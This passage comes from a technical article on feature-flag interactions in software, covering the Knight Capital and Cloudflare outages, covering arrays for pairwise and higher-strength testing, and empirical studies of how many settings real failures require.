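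Other researchers have looked for interactions in source code. *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* covers five open-source projects, in which 7% of flags interact with another flag and 33% with some other expression in the code. The number of interactions tends to grow over time, by 22% on average. They appear as nested if-statements and conditions joined by "and" or "or", so this search too finds control dependencies better than shared data. In *TS-Detector*, Rahman, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that their tool detects nested flags with a true positive rate of 86.4%.

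About 5% of the flags in the Office logs belonged to a likely pair, which is close to the 7%. Roughly one in 138,000 of all possible pairs was a likely pair, far below the one in 10,000 assumed earlier for illustration, but this count covers only one kind of interaction.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The Knight Capital loss came from a flag that meant different things in two versions of a program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events.

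Knight's order router, SMARS, took in large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent orders. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

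In 2012 Knight wrote code for a retail trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to start on August 1. The new code was to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. According to the SEC, the reuse was planned, although Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues call it accidental. The mistake came during installation, which began on July 27. Knight put the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers without a second person checking the work.

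| Code on the server | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|
| New (seven servers) | Ordinary routing | New retail programme |
| Old (one server) | Ordinary routing | Power Peg, with no working stop |

On August 1, seven servers correctly handled the orders that arrived with the flag on. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, which agrees with Hodgson's figure.

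The failure required both the flag and the old code, and the misplaced counter made the combination ruinous. If the counter had been in its original place, the eighth server would presumably still have run the wrong function, but it would have stopped once each order was filled. Installing the code in stages did not help, because the flag was not used until the retail programme began on August 1.

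From about 8:01 that morning, before trading opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were the one warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that its safeguards were inadequate, in the first case brought under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

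### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare relays web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks. On December 5, 2025, customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic had an outage of roughly 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day, including the lines of code that failed.

Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To do this, they raised the amount of each request that the company's firewall holds in memory for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They rolled this change out gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and no customer depended on it, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a flag for disabling a misbehaving rule. That second change went through a different system, which reaches the whole network within seconds.

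Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used a rule of this kind. Cloudflare's engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
if (!isKilled(rule)) {
  result.execute = runOtherRules(rule);
}

// later, when collecting the results
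if (rule.action == "execute") {
  result.execute.results = collectResults();
}
```

With the kill switch on, the program correctly skips the other rules, so it never creates `result.execute`. Later lines check only the rule's action before trying to store something in that missing object, so the program fails and the visitor gets an error page. The kill switch works with a "block" rule, and an "execute" rule works when the kill switch is off.

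The fault affected customers only if their traffic also went through an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites, and they used a standard set of firewall rules called the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset. The faulty code had been in that version for many years. The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not fail.

Cloudflare's engineers followed their standard procedure, and anyone would have expected the change to be safe. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system meant to improve reliability set off the failure. Operations flags are particularly prone to causing such failures because operators use them rarely and mostly during incidents.

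Cloudflare has since built a system that releases changes to such flags gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise, according to *Code Orange*, its 2026 report on the repairs. The company also requires new code to check that the data it receives are in the expected state. Gradual release would have limited the damage in December, though some customers would still have been the first to run the combination.

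Cloudflare names four actions: block, log, skip and execute. Each can occur with the kill switch on or off, which makes eight cases. Testing all eight on the old proxy, with the managed ruleset in place, would have produced the error.

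## Covering arrays: testing every pair of settings in a few runs

Eight cases are easy to test once someone knows which settings to combine, but usually nobody knows that in advance. A program with hundreds of flags also has too many pairs of settings to test one by one. A covering array is a short list of runs that together include every pair.

### The smallest case

A covering array has a row for each run and a column for each flag, with 1 for on and 0 for off. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines an array as having strength t if every set of t columns contains all 2^t possible rows of zeros and ones. At strength 2, also called pairwise, every two columns must contain 00, 01, 10 and 11.

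Three flags need four runs:

```
        A  B  C
run 1   0  0  0
run 2   0  1  1
run 3   1  0  1
run 4   1  1  0
```

From the first run to the last, A and B take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11. A and C take 00, 01, 11 and 10, and B and C take 00, 11, 01 and 10. Three runs are too few, because two flags have four combinations and each run tests only one of them. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes the same case for machines with Windows or Linux, an Intel or AMD processor, and one of two internet protocols. Four of the eight possible machines together cover every pair of settings.

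No run turns on all three flags. The array also lacks 001, 010 and 100, so it misses half of the eight three-way combinations. Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every triple is tested. A program that fails only when A, B and C are all on will pass all four tests, even though each pair of flags is on together in one of them.

A missing triple can also hide a fault that seems to involve only two flags. Suppose A is `new-search`, and the program reads B and C only when A is on. B and C are on together only in run 2, where A is off, so the array covers the pair without ever running their code together.

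### How many runs do pairs need?

Four runs can test every pair of settings for at most three flags. Any two flags must show each of their four combinations exactly once, so every flag must be on in exactly two runs. The six ways to choose those two runs form three pairs of opposites, such as runs 1 and 2 against runs 3 and 4. Two flags with opposite choices are never on together, so each pair of opposites can be used for only one flag.

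For two-way flags there is an exact formula, which several mathematicians found independently around 1970. The usual credit goes to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, who published it in 1973. N runs are enough for up to this many flags:

```
C(N − 1, floor(N/2) − 1)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and "floor" means rounding down. Six runs can test every pair of settings for C(5, 2) = 10 flags.

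The construction is simple enough to do by hand. Turn on all ten flags in the first run. In the other five runs, turn each flag on exactly twice, using a different pair of runs for each flag. Five runs contain ten pairs of runs, one for each flag:

```
run 1   1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
run 2   1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
run 3   1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
run 4   0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0
run 5   0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1
run 6   0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1
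```

Any two flags are both on in run 1. They are on in different pairs of the last five runs, so each is on at least once while the other is off. Together, the two pairs cover at most four of those five runs, so both flags are off in at least one.

An eleventh flag won't fit in six runs. Each flag defines two sets of runs, those in which it is on and those in which it is off, so eleven flags give 22 sets. No set can contain another, because one of the four combinations of two flags would then be missing. But by Sperner's lemma, six runs have at most 20 subsets of which none contains another. This argument works for any even number of runs, and a different theorem covers odd numbers.

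The formula gives these minimum sizes for the programs discussed earlier, if all their flags are two-way and every combination is allowed:

| Program | Flags | Fewest runs for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-flag example | 10 | 6 |
| Twenty-flag example | 20 | 8 |
| Kubernetes, 2025 | 155 | 11 |
| GitLab, 2025 | 403 | 12 |
| Chromium, 2026 | 4,824 | 16 |
| Microsoft Office, 2022 | 12,000 | 18 |

For 20 flags, eight well-chosen runs cover every combination of settings for every pair of flags. Flipping one flag at a time takes 21 runs and misses a quarter of those combinations. For Office, 18 runs would cover about 288 million such combinations.

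Eighteen runs would not be enough to test Office if some of its features crashed on their own. In this construction, each flag is on in nine of the 18 runs, so one unfinished feature that crashes the program at startup would ruin half the runs and leave any pair that appears only in them untested. With ten such features, probably no run would get past startup. Testers would first have to find the flags with ordinary faults and either fix the faults or leave those flags off.

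### Random runs and higher strengths

The minimum number of runs is harder to find for triples than for pairs. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) reports that nobody had found a general formula like the pairwise one for any higher strength, or for settings with more than two values. The minimum is known in some individual cases. Ten two-way flags need 12 runs at strength 3, and twelve need 15. The figure for twelve took two computer searches, one to find an array with 15 runs and an exhaustive one to rule out anything smaller.

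A short argument with coin tosses gives an upper limit for every case. Toss a coin for each flag in each run. A particular t-way combination, such as "A, B and C all on" for t = 3, appears in any one run with probability 2^−t. The probability that all N runs miss it is (1 − 2^−t)^N. With n flags there are C(n, t) × 2^t such combinations, so the average number missing is:

```
C(n, t) × 2^t × (1 − 2^−t)^N
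```

The number of missing combinations is always a whole number, so if this average is below 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no missing combinations. A covering array with N runs therefore exists.

For 20 flags at strength 2, the average is 760 × (3/4)^N. It is 1.02 for 23 runs and 0.76 for 24, so 24 runs are enough. At strength 3 it is 9,120 × (7/8)^N, which first drops below 1 at 69 runs. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

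| Strength | Runs for 20 flags | Runs for 12,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 68 |
| 3 | 69 | 214 |
| 4 | 175 | 576 |
| 5 | 414 | 1,438 |
| 6 | 935 | 3,425 |

These limits guarantee that an array exists, but 24 runs with settings chosen by coin toss may still miss a pair. For 20 flags, 40 such runs would cover every pair of settings with a probability of at least 99%.

The table also shows that 600 times as many flags need only about three or four times as many runs. On average, each random run covers a quarter of the pair-values still missing. Doubling the number of flags roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and about five more runs make up for that, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of flags. It can't grow more slowly, because two flags with identical columns would always have the same setting. Every flag therefore needs its own column, and N runs allow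 only 2^N different columns.

Raising the strength adds many more runs than adding flags does. A random run covers an eighth of the missing combinations at strength 3 but only one in 64 at strength 6, so the number missing falls far more slowly. At strength t, even the best array needs at least 2^t runs, because any t flags have that many combinations. Giving each setting more values also adds many runs. NIST says the number of tests is proportional to v^t log n for n settings with v values each. It advises testers to keep v below about 10 but says hundreds of settings are not a problem, and it has produced test sets for more than 2,000. It recommends testing more than pairs because some real failures need three or more conditions.

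Near the end, each random run covers only a few new combinations. Sarkar and Colbourn therefore stop early and add one run for each combination still missing. For 20 flags at strength 3, some set of 52 runs leaves at most eight combinations missing, so 60 runs are enough instead of 69. In their example, with 54 three-valued settings at strength 6, the upper bound on the number of runs needed falls from 17,236 to 13,162. The smallest array known at the time had 17,197 runs.

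For 20 two-way flags, a construction that Lawrence and colleagues credit to Roux does far better. It starts from two arrays for ten flags, one with 12 runs at strength 3 and one with 6 runs at strength 2, and gives each flag a twin. Each twin has the opposite setting to its original in the 12 runs and the same setting in the other six. Any three flags that include no pair of twins show all eight combinations in the 12 runs, because reversing a column only swaps its labels. If two of the three are twins, the 12 runs supply the combinations in which the twins differ, and the six runs supply those in which they agree.

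The result covers 20 flags in 18 runs, at most two more than the minimum. The runs with the first flag off must cover every pair of settings among the other 19 flags, which takes at least eight runs. The same is true of the runs with the first flag on, so any such array needs at least 16 runs.

### Building an array one flag at a time

Testers usually use a program to build covering arrays. A common algorithm is IPOG, which Lei, Kacker and colleagues introduced in *IPOG* by extending an older pairwise method to any strength t. It starts with every combination of values for the first t flags, then adds the other flags one by one. For each new flag, it first extends the existing runs, choosing whichever value covers more new combinations. It then adds runs to cover any combinations still missing.

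With four flags at strength 2, the algorithm starts with A and B in the runs 00, 01, 10 and 11. It adds C = 0 to the first run, where both values are equally good. In the second run it picks C = 1, which covers two new pair-values, while C = 0 would cover only one. By the same rule it picks 1 in the third run and 0 in the fourth. This gives 000, 011, 101 and 110, the array from the start of this section, which covers every pair-value of A, B and C.

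D has 12 pair-values with the other three flags. If the algorithm picks 0 whenever there is a tie, it proceeds like this:

| Run so far (A, B, C) | New pair-values if D = 0 | New pair-values if D = 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The four runs now cover 10 of the 12. The missing two are "B off, D on" and "B on, D off". No single run can contain both, so the algorithm adds two runs. A and C can have any value in the new runs, so we set them to 0. The finished array has six runs: 0000, 0111, 1010, 1101, 0001 and 0100.

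The minimum is five runs. Suppose we turn D on in all of the first four runs except 000. These runs then cover only nine of the 12 new pair-values, but the three missing ones (D off with A on, with B on and with C on) all fit into one more run, 1110. IPOG misses this solution because it chooses values for D that cover ten pair-values in the first four runs instead of nine. According to NIST, the step that adds runs is optimal for pairs, so IPOG's run beyond the minimum comes from its earlier choice of values for D.

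NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington developed ACTS, a free tool that uses IPOG. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) describes an avionics project that generated 47,040 test cases in 75 seconds, then ran and analysed them in 2.6 hours. The tests found all the faults the engineers had planted.

An older tool, AETG, builds the array one run at a time. Finding the run that covers the most missing combinations is a hard problem, so AETG makes quick, partly random choices. Microsoft's PICT is also fast and makes the best immediate choice at each step.

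Bryce and Colbourn's method chooses runs without randomness and never does worse than the coin-toss limit. It sets the flags in a new run one at a time. For each flag, it calculates how many combinations would still be missing on average with the flag on and with it off, if coin tosses decided all the later flags. It keeps the setting that leaves fewer missing. That setting is always at least as good as a coin toss, so the finished run is at least as good as an average random one.

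### Forbidden combinations

Constraints forbid some combinations of settings. Each run must obey them, and the array needs to cover only the combinations they permit. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule forbids Internet Explorer on Linux over a local network, which removes two of the 36 configurations. Nine of the other 34 are enough to cover every permitted pair. Fewer would not be enough, because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs and each run tests only one of them.

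It isn't safe to build an ordinary array and then delete the forbidden runs. Suppose the rules forbid A and B from being on together in the three-flag program. Deleting 110 also deletes the only run with A on and C off, and the only run with B on and C off. Repairing the array takes two new runs, 100 and 010, so the total rises from four to five. Yet further rules can bring the total down again:

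| Flags that must not be on together | Fewest runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| A and B | 5 | 000, 011, 101, 100, 010 |
| A and B; A and C | 4 | 100, 010, 001, 011 |
| Any two of the three | 3 | 100, 010, 001 |

A rule makes some runs impossible but also leaves fewer combinations to cover, so adding one can raise or lower the minimum number of runs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with five flags, where adding rules one at a time changes the minimum from six runs to five and back to six. If we add a fourth flag that no rule mentions to the last case in the table, the minimum doubles from three runs to six, because each of A, B and C must be on once with the new flag on and once with it off, and no two of them can be on in the same run. Four flags without rules need only five runs.

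Rules can also have consequences that nobody wrote down. If A requires B and B requires C, then A can never be on while C is off. A generator that doesn't work this out will look for a run that cannot exist. Developers rarely write down the rules between feature flags at all, so a generator might also produce runs in which the program can't start.

### Why the smallest array is hard to find

When flags are simply on or off and no combination is forbidden, the smallest pairwise array is easy to build because the formula for its size comes with a construction method. According to Serra and colleagues, the problem becomes NP-hard once rules forbid some pairs. This means that no known method solves every case and stays fast as the number of flags grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty of the general problem without constraints was still an open question in 2011.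 Lawrence and colleagues found that the proofs did not support similar claims of hardness that many articles make about covering arrays in general.

One of those proofs concerned a related problem, in which the tester needs to cover only certain pairs, such as flags in the same module. Even deciding whether four runs are enough is hard in this case. Four runs allow only three usable kinds of column, if columns that differ only by swapping on and off count as the same kind. Two flags show all four combinations only if their columns are of different kinds, so the tester has to give each flag one of the three kinds without any pair on the list sharing a kind. This is the same as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

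Serra and colleagues tested exact methods on 300 generated problems with 10 to 50 two-way flags and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. In 76 of them, including all those with 80 forbidden pairs, the rules made it impossible to cover every pair that wasn't explicitly forbidden. On the others, the exact methods often exceeded the limit of 30 minutes per problem. A faster method that doesn't guarantee the minimum number of runs solved more than twice as many. Wherever the exact methods found the minimum, the faster one found it too. It sometimes ran out of time, but on problems where both it and another tool, such as ACTS or AETG, produced an array, it never needed more runs. One to ten random rules usually raised the minimum, while 20 or more could raise or lower it.

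In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) try to get close to the minimum number of runs for larger problems, where settings have many values. They tested two tools, PICT and Jenny, and found that covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the runs. Their program therefore keeps most of PICT's runs and uses exact optimisation to choose each of the remaining ones. Finally, it looks for runs it can remove without losing a pair.

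For ten settings with ten values each, SeqTG needed 151 runs even without PICT's head start, while Jenny needed 157, PICT 170 and IPOG 176. The minimum is at least 100, since any two of these settings have 100 pairs of values. On a mixed problem with 20 settings of two to seven values, SeqTG needed 45 runs, while two older search methods needed 42. That is the minimum, because the two largest settings have seven and six values, which form 42 pairs.

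The differences shrink on large problems with constraints. Over 100 random cases, each with 30 settings of 2 to 30 values, PICT averaged 1,116 runs and SeqTG averaged 1,089, a saving of 2.4%. SeqTG takes longer when it keeps less of PICT's work. In a separate comparison, keeping 90% saved 1.5% of the runs and typically took 35 seconds, while keeping 80% saved 2.9% but took about an hour and a half.

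That extra time is worth spending if each run is slow or if testers will reuse the array. It is also worthwhile if the program can behave differently each time, as an AI agent can, so that every run needs repeating. For such systems, *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert, 2022) studies arrays in which every combination appears several times. For a program with a few hundred on/off flags and quick tests, PICT or ACTS is usually good enough, since one or two extra runs take very little time.

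## Which failures pairwise testing finds and which it misses

A pairwise array is only guaranteed to include every pair of settings, but it also includes many larger combinations by chance. If the settings in eight runs are chosen by coin toss, the probability that a particular combination appears is 66% for three flags, 40% for four and 12% for six. The smallest pairwise array for 20 flags also has eight runs, so it probably includes such combinations at similar rates. How many failures it misses depends on how many flags must have particular settings for each failure to occur.

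### The interaction rule

In 1999, researchers at NIST began going through software failure reports and counting the conditions that must hold before each failure occurs. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) bring together the results for several kinds of software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*.

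The first failures studied were in medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, analysed 342 failures that involved software. Only 109 of the recall reports had enough detail to show how many conditions were needed to trigger the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of these 109. The other three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

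The next reports came from the public bug databases for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. More than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. On the server, a single condition, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of the failures. Two conditions caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90% in total. When a report did not make clear whether a condition was necessary or just happened to be present, the researchers counted it, so the highest condition counts may be too high.

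Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports that engineers had written while developing and integrating a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. The system's failures were somewhat harder to trigger than those of the medical devices, but none needed more than six conditions.

Across the studies that Qin and colleagues summarize, 29% to 82% of failures involve one condition, 6% to 47% involve two, 2% to 19% involve three, and 1% to 7% involve four.

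Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing all pairs of inputs detected over 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interfaces.

NIST calls the general pattern the interaction rule: one or two conditions cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. If no failure needs more than t conditions, testing every t-way combination is as good as testing every possible combination, at least for settings with a few fixed values. Nobody knows t in advance, so Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest testing one more condition than past failures have needed. A team whose failures have never needed more than four conditions would test all five-way combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends four-way to six-way testing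 for very strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that faults often sit in code that runs only under certain conditions, and most conditions in code involve few variables. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) reports a count of 7,685 conditions from if and while statements in avionics software. The number of variables in these conditions has a similar distribution to the number of conditions behind failures in untested software. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (2016), Kacker and Kuhn use this idea to model how the distribution arises.

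The explanation fits control dependencies best. Nested if-statements combine their conditions, so a line inside three of them, each testing two different variables, can depend on six variables. The `short-pages` and `wide-screen` flags interact through a shared number, although neither flag's condition mentions the other.

### From inputs to flags

Most of the conditions in NIST's examples are inputs, such as a file name or an altitude, rather than flags, so failures may need fewer flags than the NIST counts suggest. Suppose a program crashes when `new-search` is on, `image-previews` is off and the user submits an empty query. NIST's method would count three conditions, but only two are flags. A pairwise array of flags is certain to include a run with those two settings, but the tester still has to submit an empty query in that run. An array of flags therefore finds such failures only when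 combined with good tests of the inputs.

The counts also leave out every failure that nobody reported or could explain. Two thirds of the medical recalls had too little detail to count, and a failure that requires many conditions is probably harder to describe than one that requires a single condition. It is also rarer. If each user's flags are set at random, with on and off equally likely, a failure that needs ten particular settings affects one configuration in 1,024, and one that needs 20 affects about one in a million. Few programs have enough users for anyone to notice the second, but in a program with a billion users it would affect about a thousand people.

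The tutorial from SBA Research reports that mature software has mostly complicated failures left, because testing and use remove the easy ones first. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found no clear difference between finished products and software in development, and the failures of the medical devices, which were already on the market, were easier to trigger. They also point out that some famous failures were triggered by a single condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was greater than that of earlier rockets, which caused a number conversion to fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field crashed the ship's network.

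The limit of six is only an observation. Anyone can write a program that fails only when seven particular flags are on, and one of the studies below includes a real fault that needs seven settings to trigger it.

### Every configuration of JHipster

We can't tell from bug reports how many failures nobody has encountered. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this problem by testing every configuration of a real program, JHipster. It generates the code for a web application from the user's choice of database, login method, build tool and other features. Its 48 options and 15 constraints allow 162,508 configurations. The researchers left out some that were of little interest or hard to automate, such as those with Oracle's database, and made a few other changes, which gave them 26,256 configurations to test.

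The researchers generated an application for each configuration, compiled it, built it and ran its tests. Two people spent four months building the system that did this. The tests ran on 80 machines over four nights and took 4,376 hours of computing time, or ten minutes per configuration.

More than a third of the configurations, 9,376, failed. JHipster's lead developer, Julien Dubois, told the researchers that this version was a major and stable release. He knew of some of the interactions but not how many configurations they affected.

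To find the causes, the researchers searched for combinations of options that failed in every configuration containing them. They found five pairs and one combination of four, but no single option that always failed. The most common cause was combining the database MariaDB with the build tool Gradle, which accounted for 3,519 failures because a template lacked a line. The four-way fault affected the 1,468 configurations that used MariaDB and Docker in a monolithic application without a search engine. Another 128 configurations would not compile because they combined the database MongoDB with login through a social network.

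The paper attributes 99.1% of the failures to the six faults, but its counts for them add up to 9,134, or 97.4%. The researchers traced the other 242 failures to problems in their own test system, including network errors.

Because they knew the result for every configuration, Halin and colleagues could calculate exactly what a smaller test would have found:

| How the configurations were chosen | Number | Faults found, out of six |
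|---|---|---|
| JHipster developers' own choice | 12 | 0 |
| At random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| All options on except one, for each option | 34 | 2.4 on average |
| All options off except one, for each option | 34 | 3.1 on average |
| At random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Pairwise array | 41 | 5 |
| At random | 126 | 5.3 on average |
| Three-way array | 126 | 6 |
| At random | 374 | 5.6 on average |
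| Four-way array | 374 | 6 |

The pairwise array would have taken about seven hours of computing instead of 4,376. It found five faults, presumably the five that involve two options. The three-way array also found the four-way fault, although three-way coverage does not guarantee this.

Random choice did almost as well as pairwise testing. The pairwise array's advantage is that it includes every valid pair, even rare ones that a random sample would probably miss. Only 128 of the 26,256 configurations combine MongoDB with social login, so a random sample of 41 would include that pair about 18% of the time. The same sample would include the four-way fault about 90% of the time, because the fault affects more than ten times as many configurations. It was bad luck that the pairwise array missed it. With on/off flags that can be set independently, any pair of settings is four times as common as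 any four-way combination. In JHipster, constraints and options with many values make some pairs far rarer than some four-way combinations.

JHipster's developers chose their 12 configurations largely for popularity, using data that users sent in. All 12 passed. Twelve configurations chosen at random would all pass only about once in 200 times, so the popular configurations were less likely to fail than the rest. The developers told the researchers that a random sample could miss a fault in a very popular option, which would force them to make an emergency release. Gradle was a less popular option, used in fewer than 20% of installations.

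That is a reasonable use of 12 tests, but it left users to find the other faults. The release came out in mid-August 2016. The MongoDB fault was reported and fixed on August 27, the MariaDB and Gradle fault a month later, and the four-way fault on November 24.

JHipster applies its options when it generates code, whereas a program checks feature flags while it runs. Several of JHipster's faults are lines missing from a template, and a program with ordinary flags may have fewer such faults. JHipster's failure rate, a third of all configurations, may therefore not hold for other programs.

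### Faults in Linux and other C programs

*A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) starts from 135 faults that developers already knew about, collected from 24 open-source programs, including Linux, Apache and Firefox. The options in these programs decide which lines of code the compiler includes. In the image library Libpng, for example, one option includes a function that uses a variable, and a second option includes the line that declares the variable. With the first on and the second off, the code does not compile.

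Some of these faults need only one option to be on or off:

| Options that must have a particular setting | Faults | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 56% |
| 2 | 38 | 84% |
| 3 | 12 | 93% |
| 4 | 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 98% |
| 6 | 2 | 99% |
| 7 | 1 | 100% |

The figures look much like NIST's. The 84% for one or two options overstates the share of interaction failures that pairwise testing can find, because it includes 75 faults that depend on a single option, which any run with that option on (or off, depending on the fault) can reveal. Of the 60 interaction failures, 38 (63%) need just two settings. The same correction applies to the NIST data. On the Apache server, about 60% of the failures needed two or more conditions, and only about half of these needed exactly two.

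Results for Linux alone are similar. Halin and colleagues report that 22 of the 43 Linux configuration bugs that Abal and colleagues examined were two-way interactions. Three-way interactions were the next most common.

Kacker and Kuhn wrote in 2016 that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six variables. The seven-option fault in the table appeared the same year. It occurs when all seven options are off, so a single run with every option off triggers it. A fault that needed four of the options on and three off would be much harder to find.

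Medeiros and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing configurations. They treated each source file separately and counted a fault as found if the sample included a configuration in which it occurs. Pairwise and all higher-strength arrays found more than 92% of the 135 faults, and five-way and six-way arrays found all of them. Two configurations, one with everything on and one with everything off, found nearly 80%. Switching on every optional block of code at least once found only two thirds, because this method doesn't require testing what happens when a block is absent.

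Combining a pairwise array with runs that turn off one option at a time worked well, covering 131 of the faults with an average of 3.5 configurations per file. So few configurations were needed because each file contains few options, about three on average in a Linux source file.

The researchers could take constraints into account for only two programs, Linux and BusyBox, which had 47 of the faults. Linux's options are subject to 293,826 constraints. With constraints applied, the pairwise tool now needed 30 configurations per file and included 33 of the 47 faults, down from 39. It missed some pairs that it should have covered because it used shortcuts to handle the constraints. An attempt to build a three-way array for Linux ran out of memory on a machine with 120 gigabytes.

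Turning off one option at a time did better in this test. It found 38 of the 47 faults with only 1.1 configurations per file. The comparison favours this method, because Abal and colleagues had proposed it after studying 42 Linux faults, and 30 of the faults in the test came from their collection. In JHipster, the same method did worse than a random sample of the same size would have.

Seven more Linux faults involved several files at once, so the researchers had to sample settings for the whole program. Turning options on or off one at a time found all seven but took about 8,000 configurations. Two runs, one with everything on and one with everything off, found five. The researchers knew of no tool that could build a pairwise array for so many options. If options could be combined freely, the construction in the previous section would cover every pair of Linux's 26,427 options in 19 runs,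 but the rules on which options can be combined would almost certainly forbid most of those runs.

Another approach is to run a program and observe which options affect its behaviour. *iGen* (2019) describes a tool that infers the combinations of settings under which each part of a program runs. On some of the programs in the study, its results largely matched those from running every configuration. This suggests that a program's behaviour often depends on far fewer combinations than its options allow. But iGen can infer only simple patterns, such as "A and B" or "A or B", and *GenTree* (2021) reports that real programs also have more complicated ones.

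### Measuring how much a set of tests covers

Many teams have tests that do not form a complete array, but they can still calculate what share of all t-way combinations those tests include. In the earlier example, flipping one flag at a time covered three quarters of all pair-values. In a 2026 study, Qin and colleagues examined whether this share predicts how many faults a set of tests finds.

One study generated more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests for eight programs and compared several measures of coverage with the number of faults found. Overall, the share of three-way combinations a set covered was the best predictor of how many faults it found. Two-way coverage reaches 100% too soon to separate good sets from very good ones. Above three-way, there are so many combinations that even a good set covers only a small share of them.

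How well coverage predicted the number of faults varied greatly between programs. Qin and colleagues measured this with R², which is 0 if coverage doesn't help with the prediction and 1 if it predicts the number perfectly. For randomly chosen tests, three-way coverage had an average R² of 0.59. With all options included, R² was 0.89 for the text tool sed and 0.81 for Linux, but 0.31 for the compression program gzip and 0.25 for the build tool make. A team that knows only its coverage can't tell how well it predicts the number of faults in its own program.

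Two features of the study probably make coverage look like a better predictor of fault detection than it is. First, larger test sets cover more combinations and find more faults, so part of the relationship may reflect the number of tests. Second, for Linux, BusyBox and the website software Drupal, the researchers recorded each real fault as a combination of settings and counted it as found when a test included that combination. Coverage and faults found are therefore nearly the same measure for these programs. For the other five, the researchers planted artificial faults and ran the tests.

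Measuring coverage also takes time. Qin and colleagues found that calculating how different the tests are from each other, for example by counting the settings in which two tests differ, is much quicker. Most of these quicker measures predicted faults less well than coverage did.

### When the right run misses the fault

Medeiros and colleagues also assumed that testing a configuration reveals every fault in it. In practice, somebody has to recognise the failure. Missing variables stop compilation, and a crash is hard to overlook. But when Alice has both call waiting and call forwarding, nothing crashes, and a test passes unless somebody has specified which feature should take the call. Testers call such a statement of the correct result an oracle, and a covering array doesn't supply one.

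Although the JHipster study ran all 26,256 configurations, its tests executed on average only 45% of the lines of Java code and 32% of the lines of JavaScript. They would have missed any interaction failure in the remaining code, so the six faults found are a minimum.

Tests can also fail when the software has no fault. At one point 2,325 JHipster configurations failed with the same message about a broken network connection. The researchers realised their own machines were probably the cause and tested those configurations again.

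One fault can also hide another in the same run. The four-run array for flags A, B and C in the previous section was 000, 011, 101 and 110. Suppose the program crashes at startup when A and B are both on, and shows wrong prices when A is on and C is off. Only run 110 contains either combination, and it crashes before it shows a price. The tester finds the crash but misses the wrong prices, a two-way failure, even though the array covers every pair.

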